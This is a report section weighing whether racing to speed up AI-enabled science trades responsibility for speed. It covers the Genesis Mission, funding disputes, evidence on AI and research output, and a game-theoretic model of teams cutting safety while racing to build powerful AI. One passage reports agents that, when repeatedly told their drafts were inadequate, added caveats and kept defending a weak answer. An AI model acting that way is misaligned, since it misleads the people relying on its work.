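# Does racing to accelerate AI-enabled science trade responsibility for speed?

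## AI-enabled science and the programmes meant to speed it up

AI-enabled science is research in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a substantial part of the work, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments or analysing results. Scientists have relied on computers for calculation since the 1940s, but newer software can take research through several steps before a person has to look at it. Since 2025 the United States, Britain, the European Union and China have adopted plans to speed up science with such tools, and the largest AI companies have started their own science programmes. Many of the people in charge describe the effort as a race, usually between the United States and China.

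Critics say that racing to accelerate AI-enabled science trades responsibility for speed. Defenders answer that a cure delayed by five years comes too late for the people who die in the meantime, and that a rival will not wait. The dispute covers many uses of AI, so this section starts with what the systems do in a laboratory.

### What AI does in a research cycle

Researchers usually form a hypothesis, design a test, run the experiment, analyse the results and write a paper, and the findings suggest the next hypothesis. They can use AI at any of these stages.

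The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads AXIS, a project seeking better ways to extract rare-earth elements, the metals in strong magnets and many electronic devices. The Vanguard USA reports in *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* that the team will use chemical language models, which learn from written descriptions of molecules much as a chatbot learns from text. The models will generate molecules that should bind a chosen rare-earth ion and release it when switched electrically. Each molecule is in effect a small hypothesis, which the researchers will check with laboratory experiments and neutron measurements. The approach is meant to reduce the number of wasted tests.

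At the design stage, AI mostly replaces slow calculation. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a fusion demonstration device called SPARC, leads a team that will train surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations. Operators could then plan the next fusion pulse from the control room. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, has a project to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

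Experiments are harder to hand over to software because something has to move the samples. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results inform the software's next choice, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. At the A-Lab, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California opened in 2023, robots mix and heat powders, an X-ray instrument identifies what has formed, and software picks the next recipe. Other systems automate only part of the process. Northeastern University is developing an automated assistant that helps tune one instrument at an accelerator facility and leaves the choice of experiment to physicists.

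Analysis is the oldest use of computers in science, and AI extends it to archives too large for anyone to read. NASA holds more than 150 petabytes of data from its missions (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and wants AI tools to find patterns in data from instruments that no one has compared. Language models can also draft text for papers and summarise earlier literature. In 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, presented a system that produced a research idea in machine learning, ran the computer experiments and wrote the manuscript.

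Sakana named its system The AI Scientist, and the phrase has become a general term for an AI system that carries out several linked steps of research with little human direction. Darío Gil, a US official, has described AI systems that would conduct the whole chain from hypothesis to analysis. "This five years ago was science fiction," he told an audience in Washington, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Most of the projects above are more modest. They speed up one step and leave people to connect it to the next, so a chemist still sees the molecule before anyone makes it. How often a person is involved between steps will matter a good deal in deciding who is responsible.

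### The Genesis Mission

The largest public programme of this kind is the Genesis Mission in the United States. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on 24 November 2025. The order opens by claiming that America "is in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and it presents AI-enabled science as part of the effort to win. Trump called for work "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and a partial ancestor of the Department of Energy and its national laboratories.

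The energy secretary carries out the mission, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gives it general direction across the government. Gil runs it day to day. He spent 22 years at IBM and led its research division before becoming the department's under secretary for science, overseeing 17 national laboratories and some 40,000 scientists, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026).

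At the centre of the mission is the American Science and Security Platform. Under the order it has to bring together, in one secure system:

- the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing;
- federal scientific datasets, which the order describes as the largest such collection in the world;
- foundation models (large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences;
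- AI agents, meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to explore designs and evaluate experimental results;
- tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing.

The last item points towards the closed loop of an autonomous laboratory. The order also attaches cybersecurity and user-vetting duties to the platform.

Trump gave the secretary short deadlines: 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 240 days to review which federal laboratories could run AI-directed experiments with robots. The secretary had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. A report to the president is due after a year and annually after that. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the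 department unveiled its platform within the year.

The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order does not mention this goal. The Department of Energy (2025) announced it the same day in a release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*. FedScoop counts it among the goals that officials added later. At a supercomputing conference in November 2026, Gil said that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that he wants to double what that money yields, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

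Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. That is fast but not implausible, though progress would be hard to judge because productivity is output divided by input, and science has no agreed unit of output. The annual report must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but a laboratory can publish more without learning much. Productivity also rises when input falls, so a country could double it by halving its research budget and keeping output steady. Gil's addition of "impact" presumably rules out counting that as success, though impact is no easier to measure.

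#### The first year

The department invited proposals in March 2026 with $293 million on offer, and by Gil's count it received more than 5,000. In July it chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, the department's own laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. In October the Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, added 12 larger Phase II awards and six smaller ones, and gave the first-year total as 297. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's newer name for AI, and in these announcements it covers quite ordinary machine learning.)

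In July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Not all of this is new research money, because the agencies' contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar support, which helps laboratories that are short of computers but cannot cover technicians' salaries.

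The department's own grants are much smaller. *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* (UA.News) cites a Science News figure of $434 million for the first year. If that second-hand figure is right, the 12 Phase II projects share $159 million over three years, and the other 285 grants average a little under $1 million each. Most of those 285 run for nine months. So far, Genesis looks more like a very large round of pilot grants around a shared computing platform than like the Manhattan Project.

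#### The dispute over 2027 funding

Gil wants the programme to grow, and told FedScoop in November that a lack of money keeps it from having the effect it should. Congress has supported the mission but has not been convinced by the budget. In April 2026 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee Genesis, and proposed to take the money from unspent infrastructure funds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the same request would have cut the department's Office of Science, a main federal funder of the physical sciences, by 13% to $7.1 billion.

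The House Appropriations Committee left the $1.2 billion out of its bill and proposed $8.5 billion for the Office of Science, including support for Genesis. It also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). In November the Senate committee proposed capping Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million.

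Neither figure had become law by early December. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. The law firm Akin reported in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March 2027. That would leave the decision to the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majorities.

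People disagree about whether Genesis adds to American science or takes resources from it. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, welcomed the grants but worried that they came with a proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across the universities (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The dispute matters for speed as well as fairness, because a programme that accelerates some fields while others lose half their funding may not speed up science as a whole.

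### Ten times faster by 2030, and the programmes elsewhere

Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, sponsor a more ambitious target. Their American Science Acceleration Project aims to make American science "ten times faster by 2030". Counted from 2025, that means growth of nearly 60% a year, compared with 7% for the Genesis goal. Gil himself has spoken of a hundredfold acceleration. None of these multiples has a stated baseline, so it seems best to treat them as statements of ambition.

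The Office of Senator Heinrich's *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)* sets out five areas of work. Three concern resources: more usable data, more computing power and better AI, including assistants that take over routine tasks. The fourth is collaboration between disciplines. The fifth, process, bears most directly on safeguards. The senators want to streamline regulation and use automated testing so that vaccines and treatments reach the market "in weeks or months rather than years". The plan has no budget or designated agency to run it, so for now it is closer to a campaign than to a programme like Genesis.

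Its endorsers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, two groups that campaign for stronger rules on AI. Wanting faster science is evidently compatible with wanting safeguards, at least in public endorsements.

Other governments have similar plans. Britain published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, backed by up to £137 million, with drug discovery as an early priority. The European Commission adopted a European Strategy for AI in Science in October 2025. Its main instrument, RAISE, is meant to pool computing power, data and researchers across the member states. China's State Council listed science and technology first among the fields of application in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, and called for AI to speed up discovery.

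The companies that supply these programmes also compete with one another. In February 2025, Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, introduced an "AI co-scientist" that generates hypotheses. Anthropic began giving researchers free use of its models that spring, and OpenAI set up a science team, OpenAI for Science, later in the year. All three are partners in Genesis, along with Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD. A company that gives a national laboratory free access to a model helps the laboratory but also gains a user, which is one reason to expect commercial competition to continue whatever governments decide.

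### The charge in four premises

Critics seldom set the complaint out in full. In its most defensible form it has four premises:

1. Governments and companies run these programmes as races.
2. A race gives its entrants reason to cut safeguards.
3. The safeguards they would cut protect against serious harm, or keep someone answerable.
4. Entrants could keep those safeguards at an acceptable cost in speed.

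The conclusion is that racing without those safeguards trades responsibility for speed.

Speed here means the time from a question to a result that people can rely on, not the number of papers per month. A race is a contest in which the reward depends on finishing before others, so any entrant that slows down alone loses out. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm from research less likely or less severe, or makes errors easier to find and correct. Harm includes injury to people or the environment and the damage done when someone acts on a false finding. Responsibility means both taking reasonable care to prevent harm and answerability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and accept its consequences. Trading responsibility for speed means accepting less responsibility in order to get more speed.

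The four premises could all be true while a particular programme kept every safeguard it started with, because the second premise describes only a motive, and people do not act on every motive they have. Showing that a programme has traded responsibility for speed therefore takes evidence about that programme. The charge of irresponsibility depends mostly on the fourth premise, because dropping a safeguard might be the responsible choice if keeping it meant giving up nearly all the benefit of the research.

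Someone can deny each premise, and for most of them the deniers include people who run or sponsor the programmes.

Gil sometimes denies that Genesis is a race in the damaging sense. He told El País that "America first" does not mean America alone, and the executive order provides for international collaboration. He and the laboratory directors have also declined to define Genesis's success by any single outcome, so it has no finish line. Yet in April 2026 he warned that the United States could not afford to fall behind China, and added, "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time." The first premise is therefore well supported as a description of how officials talk, but less so as a description of the rewards. Being first matters for a patent or a weapon, but a published finding about enzymes is also useful to the country that came second. The premise fits the senators' project even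 less well, since they compare it to building the interstate highways.

Some officials dispute the second premise, holding that speed and standards go together. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, promised that the mission would bring patients treatments faster "while upholding the rigorous scientific standards" that earn public trust. Heinrich and Rounds go further and expect automated testing to exceed current safety standards. They may be right about some tests. But these are statements of intent, and they don't specify what an agency will do when a deadline conflicts with a standard.

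Others would deny the third premise and say that much of what a hurried programme cuts protects nobody. The senators' aim of "reducing unnecessary obstacles to innovation" fits this view. Hardly anyone defends unnecessary obstacles, so the disagreement is over which obstacles are unnecessary, and it has to be settled safeguard by safeguard. Gil responds differently to people who worry about the risks of scaling AI quickly. He expects them to change their minds once the systems have advanced fusion or quantum computing. That is a forecast about opinion, and a useful result in fusion would be little evidence about the risks of AI in, say, virology.

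Defenders of speed have most reason to attack the fourth premise. When a discovery is delayed, people lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Bhattacharya appeals to this loss when he says that patients with cancer and rare diseases "cannot afford to wait decades". Gil makes a strategic version of the argument, that China may take the lead during the time lost to a safeguard. Both arguments depend on how much is lost. A month's delay matters a great deal if AI is really bringing cures forward by years, but much less if the slow part of medicine is one that AI has not reached.

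## What faster science is worth, and how much faster it has become

Whether AI brings cures forward depends on which part of the work it makes faster. People use "faster science" to mean at least four things:

- more output, when researchers produce more papers, designs or candidate molecules in a year;
- shorter tasks, when a single experiment or analysis takes less time;
- earlier discovery, when someone establishes a result sooner than anyone would have otherwise;
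- earlier benefit, when a treatment or technology reaches people sooner.

The charge that the programmes trade responsibility for speed is about making discoveries sooner, while the claim that people die because of delay is about people benefiting sooner. More output and shorter tasks often help with both, but not necessarily.

In an invented example, a drug company's chemists test 200 molecules a year, each round of design and testing takes six weeks, and they choose a candidate after three years. Clinical trials and approval take another eight years. With AI, the chemists test 800 molecules a year in two-week rounds. If they find the same candidate in one year, patients could have the drug after nine years instead of eleven. Making the laboratory stage three times as fast would shorten the whole wait by 18%. The gain disappears if the company already has more candidates than it can afford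 to put into trials, because the new one has to wait. And if the company has misunderstood the disease, the drug will fail in patients however quickly the chemists found it.

AI research on diagnosing COVID-19 is an example of output without benefit. *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, by Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), cites a review of more than 400 papers on the subject. Because of flaws in their methods, none of the papers produced a clinically useful tool.

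### The case for speed

When a treatment arrives a year late, the people who die of the disease in that year miss any benefit it could have given them. Nobody can name these people in advance, and no official has to answer for their deaths as one would for approving a harmful drug, so institutions have reason to give them too little weight. *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), the White House report that Kratsios delivered to the president in July, makes this complaint about American regulators, calling them "blind to the costs of inaction".

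The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the loss by citing Jacob Trefethen, a grantmaker in global health. He has listed medical technologies that scientists could build but probably won't have within five years, such as a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Together they would save about 3.6 million lives a year, so delaying the whole list by a month would mean about 300,000 more deaths. Any single decision would have a far smaller effect, because no one safeguard delays every item and a vaccine saves nobody until health services deliver it. Even 1% of that figure, though, would be 3,000 deaths for each month of delay.

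Similar reasoning applies to energy. Until cheaper clean power is available, people will keep burning fuels that pollute the air and warm the climate, and utilities will keep building plants that burn them for decades. IFP gives no comparable count of lives for energy. The delay it complains about also comes after discovery, when conservation groups can block new projects.

A separate argument starts from the observation that progress takes more and more research. According to the White House report, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about eighty-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. At that rate an eighty-fold fall takes 57 years, so the figure seems to describe the period up to about 2010 rather than the present. Chipmakers need more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of transistors as they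 did in the early 1970s. In farming, research effort has grown between three-fold and 25-fold since 1969, depending on the measure, while yields have kept growing at roughly the same rate.

If each advance takes more work than the last, a country has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace, and it will eventually run short of people or money. AI systems that do research work would ease the shortage. This is probably the best reason to want AI in science, because it holds whether or not China is catching up.

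One objection is that science naturally slows down because scientists make the easy discoveries first. Kratsios answers that fields have looked finished before. A professor told the young Max Planck that physics was nearly complete, and Planck went on to help found quantum theory. This example shows that such predictions can be wrong, but not that AI will open the next field.

By the administration's own diagnosis, much of the delay in science lies outside the tasks that AI speeds up. The same report blames much of the slowdown on institutions. Investigators spend nearly half their federally funded research time on paperwork, some grants take up to 20 months to arrive, and universities reward many small papers over one ambitious attempt. Kratsios accepts that these bottlenecks will slow even the most capable AI. He adds that the cost of generating results has fallen steeply, while the cost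 of verifying them has not.

IFP is also selective about what to accelerate. It argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters as much as the pace, and that markets will neglect some of the most valuable ones, including treatments that nobody can patent. It wants government to speed up those technologies, along with defences against misuse of AI. Its best example of earlier benefit is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, which IFP estimates was more than ten times the normal speed. IFP credits incentives for manufacturers, coordination across government and streamlined regulation, and does not list AI as a cause.

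### Nelson's reply to the senators

In June 2025 the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for part of 2022, responded to the senators' plan to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In her *Science* editorial, *Ten times faster is not 10 times better* (Nelson, 2025), she welcomed the plan as a hopeful sign amid cuts to research but objected to using speed as its measure.

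Nelson's first premise is that American research already struggles with unequal access and public mistrust, and that acceleration alone will make both worse. She points out that advanced computing mostly serves established researchers at elite institutions, and argues that poorer institutions will fall further behind if data also need sophisticated preparation for AI use. This is plausible, but it depends on who gets the tools. A programme that gave them to poorer universities first, as she recommends, could speed up science and still narrow the gap.

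Next she argues that AI models trained on past literature may push researchers towards small advances and away from findings that overturn a field. Her example is Barbara McClintock, who discovered that pieces of DNA can move around the genome. McClintock's colleagues at first rejected her work because it contradicted what they believed. The example gives the argument limited support, because those colleagues rejected the work without AI. Experts already resist surprising findings, and for the premise to hold, AI must make them resist more. Researchers have tried to measure something close to this, with mixed results.

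The case for faster science also depends on who controls the results and who gains from them. Public money paid for the forerunner of the internet and for satellite navigation, and the benefits spread widely. The Human Genome Project and AlphaFold helped other scientists because their creators shared what they had made. Nelson also wants more care for people who supply the data, including respect for those who refuse. None of this is an argument against speed itself, but a discovery's owner can benefit from it well before everyone else does.

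Finally, Nelson holds that accelerated science must remain regulated. She argues that American drug companies succeed because of strict safety standards, since approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives people grounds to trust a product. Where credibility decides whether anyone adopts a result, she says, "speed without legitimacy is self-defeating." This is her most direct answer to concerns about the harm of delay, because patients don't benefit from a treatment they refuse. IFP, which calls the FDA's process needlessly onerous, could reply that public trust depends on only some parts of that process. The later section on safeguards and delay considers how much time the checks add.

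These premises are good reasons to count access and safety among a programme's goals. They don't establish Nelson's stronger claim that supercharging the present system risks more than it achieves, because she estimates neither the risks nor the achievements.

### Production and progress

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote to the senators four days after Nelson's editorial appeared. They support the aim of faster innovation but think further incentives to adopt AI could be counterproductive.

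They first argue that researchers don't need the push. Scientists who use AI already publish more and advance sooner, so those who can use it well mostly do, and the rest lack the expertise or work on problems that don't suit it. They then distinguish production from progress. The numbers of papers and researchers have grown enormously, but most signs of progress have not kept up. New papers displace earlier work less often, Nobel committees increasingly honour discoveries from decades ago, and new concepts have entered the literature no faster since the early 2000s.

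Kapoor and Narayanan then describe how AI could widen the gap. Researchers who lack training in machine learning make errors with it that reviewers miss. Researchers also shift their attention to questions with plenty of data. And people can mistake accurate prediction for understanding, as astronomers did for centuries when they predicted the movements of planets using a model with the Earth at the centre. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see money go to training, replication and subjects where AI is of little use.

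The White House and its critics are working from much the same evidence. Both accept that progress has slowed relative to the effort put in and complain that universities reward quantity. The White House concludes that science needs AI, while Kapoor and Narayanan, at Princeton, conclude that science doesn't need more output. Who is right depends on the cause of the slowdown. If researchers are short of time, AI should help. If they already produce too much work that nobody checks, making papers easier to produce will make things worse. The historical record can't settle the question because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, the slowdown began before most scientists used AI. More recent studies come somewhat closer to settling it.

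### More papers

A much-quoted estimate of AI's effect on output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three servers, covering January 2018 to June 2024. Software flagged abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and the researchers counted an author as an AI user from the first flagged abstract onwards. AI users went on to post more papers than similar authors: 36% more on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv, and 60% more on the social science server SSRN.

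Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a serious fault in this way of dating adoption. It makes output seem to rise after "adoption" even if nothing has changed. If the software has a probability *p* of flagging any one paper, an author who posts *n* papers in a month has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of receiving at least one flag. With *p* at 0.2, that is 20% for one paper and 49% for three, so the method tends to place adoption in a productive month. The months before adoption, by definition, contain no flagged papers, so they are less productive than average.

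Renault and colleagues then replaced the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. When they counted authors as adopters after their first abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", output rose by 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.36 they got with a detector. Flagging papers at random gave 0.30. They claim only that this design cannot show an effect of AI on output, not that there is none. The 36% figure is therefore poor evidence for either side.

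Contaldi (2026) avoids the problem by counting all submissions to arXiv, whoever wrote them. From January 2022 to November 2025, submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year, close to the archive's historical rate. Chatbots became common in those years but had no visible effect on the totals. From December 2025 to September 2026, soon after companies released AI agents that can work through long tasks, submissions in the same fields were 17% above trend. Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Two-thirds of that growth came from more people submitting papers, rather than a few people submitting many.

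The increase is largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. In theoretical particle physics, annual growth went from 4% to 22%, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14% to 11%. Quantitative biology produced fewer papers than the year before. This is roughly what we would expect if AI had sped up desk work but not experiments.

Contaldi cannot tell which papers involved AI, so relies on the timing of the surge and its pattern across fields. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) examines the same surge in mathematics with a different statistical method and also finds more people submitting, along with a marked rise in repeat submissions. There is less direct evidence of AI use. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI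 rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August. Submissions that August were 79% higher than a year earlier. For AI to explain all the unusual growth, it would have to be involved in roughly 40% of the papers, so either many authors are not disclosing their use of it or something else is also contributing to the growth.

More submissions also mean more work for the people who check them. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written work. Old shortcuts for spotting weak papers are also failing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers.

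### Breadth and originality

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI's effect on what scientists work on, and *Nature* later accepted it. The study covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 that used AI methods, and experts checked a sample of its choices. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

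These multiples compare AI users with other scientists, and successful laboratories may simply have adopted AI first. The gap persists among scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers say they cannot fully establish the cause. Kapoor and Narayanan quoted an earlier version of the study, in which AI users published only 67% more papers. The figure changed too much between versions to rely on.

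Hao and colleagues measured breadth by converting each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The spread of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers, and papers that cited the same AI work were 22% less likely to cite one another. The team attributes this to scientists using AI on subjects that already have plenty of data. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also reports that AI-based work from 2004 to 2024 concentrated on fewer topics, and that journals retracted it more often.

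The 4.63% narrowing supports Nelson and the Princeton authors, but it is modest, and most of the papers studied used older forms of machine learning. Other studies point the opposite way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored more than a million publications for creativity, defined as novelty combined with later citation. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. That is a large difference, but counting citations favours fashionable methods. The analysis also uses ten-year citation counts, which are complete only for papers published by about 2015, long before ChatGPT.

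One of the newer AI tools seems to have broadened what people read. Kusumegi and colleagues' evidence for this does not depend on their disputed dating rule. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, readers who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often than readers who came through Google, and they turned to newer and less-cited papers.

Two papers from 2026 give different impressions of whether the resulting work is more original. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), which draws on earlier studies, lists five measures of research productivity that do not rise and fall together, and finds no gain in novelty or disruption to match the growth in papers. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026), an original study of citation patterns, reports that disruption has risen since 2023 alongside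 AI-assisted writing, though authors do not draw on a wider range of fields. The first paper bases its claim about disruption on research published in 2023, so the two may describe different periods. Disruption scores are also based on citation patterns, so a paper can score highly by displacing earlier ones even if it is wrong.

### Time saved on a task

Contaldi also saved time by having an AI agent do most of the work on his paper. On 22 October 2026, he had a complete draft about 3.75 hours after asking the first question. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote and ran the analysis code, retrieved some 12,000 records, and produced the figures and the text. Contaldi stepped in about 60 times. He estimates that the same analysis would conventionally have taken at least a working week, which makes the agent roughly ten times as fast. That comparison covers only the time to a draft,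 before any outside review, but there would still be a saving even if his estimate were much too high.

He had chosen the question himself and could judge the answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent that had to supply more of the judgement itself. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so that the agent could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

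The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished manuscripts. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had answered a question on this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In effect, the agents reached a poor answer quickly and spent the remaining days defending it. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When their own AI reviewers repeatedly told them the drafts were not good enough, they added caveats instead of changing course.

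The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes them less likely to be specific to one system. Stronger models have since appeared, including the one Contaldi used, so the result may not last. As of July 2026, though, agents could speed up tasks within a research project much more reliably than they could shorten the time it takes to reach a finding.

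### Earlier discovery and earlier benefit

The best evidence that AI leads to earlier discoveries concerns AlphaFold. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein of the effects of AlphaFold 2's release. Basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins with known structures. Scientists could apparently start on questions that would otherwise have waited for years of laboratory work, and in this case AI drew attention towards neglected subjects instead of crowded ones. The result may not carry over to general-purpose agents, because AlphaFold is a specialised system trained on decades of careful measurements. More research on a protein is also only a step towards a discovery about it.

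None of these studies measures whether AI has brought a benefit to people sooner. The White House report describes American drug approvals as flat, but that is little evidence about AI's effect, because a medicine that chemists began designing with the new tools in 2023 would probably still be in trials. The evidence so far supports two of the four kinds of speed: more output in fields where people work at a desk, and shorter tasks. The evidence for earlier discovery is a few promising cases, and for earlier benefit there is only a forecast. The forecast may be right, and if so, delay will lead to avoidable deaths. But officials cannot yet justify dropping a safeguard by pointing to patients whom faster AI-enabled science is already saving.

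## When a race gives researchers reason to cut corners

People who want to hurry AI-enabled science also argue that somebody else will get there first. The argument holds only for a race in the strict sense, where anyone who slows down while the others don't loses out. Officials and journalists use the word more loosely, and in some of the contests they call races, nobody has a reason to drop a safeguard.

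### Races, arms races and races in name

Ordinary competition rewards whoever does better, even if doing so takes longer. When two companies compete to sell laboratory robots, the one that spends an extra year making its robot reliable may win most of the customers. If the same two companies want a patent on the same invention, they are racing, because the first to file gets the patent even if the other was more careful.

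In an arms race, rivals keep building weapons to stay level or pull ahead. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, described in Time in 2023 how both sides spend heavily and neither gains on the other, yet a side that stopped alone would lose. An arms race has no set end, so the two sides have no obvious point at which to restore the precautions they dropped.

Rivals can also race mainly because they say they are racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI developers are going fast and calling it a race, but doubts that speed is clearly good for them, "even selfishly". She compares them to chess champions who play hard against one another and would appear to be in a tournament whether or not there was one.

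An entrant's reason to cut corners depends partly on what it would lose by coming second. Scientists do lose something, but less than is commonly believed in laboratories. The economists Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied teams of biologists who lost a contest to publish the same discovery. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. A company that comes second may lose a patent or a customer. A country loses little by coming second to most published findings, but coming second to a weapon could be disastrous. A national programme such as Genesis therefore includes several kinds of contest, only some of which are races.

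### A model of racing teams

Some arithmetic can show how much pressure a genuine race puts on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They meant the model to apply also to other technologies where the first to finish gains a large advantage.

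Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means a slower team, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

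Suppose two teams are racing, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and because a win is worth 1, it gains 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster, but that risk matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to cut safety.

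As safety falls, winning is worth less, because a win more often ends in disaster. At *s* = 0.5, the gain from another small cut has shrunk to 0.005, equal to the loss, and both teams stop cutting. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is now 50%, so each team's chance of building a working AI has fallen to 25%, from 50% when both were careful. Both are worse off by their own standards.

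For any number of teams *n*, a small cut of size ε brings a gain of ε*se*/μ and costs ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Five teams with the same μ and *e* settle at a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. Two teams that mind losing only half as much, with *e* at 0.5, have no reason to cut safety at all, and the risk is zero.

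This zero is fragile. If μ falls from 1 to 0.8, so that capability matters less and corner-cutting matters more, the risk goes from zero to 20%. The result also depends on ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues derived separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
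|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

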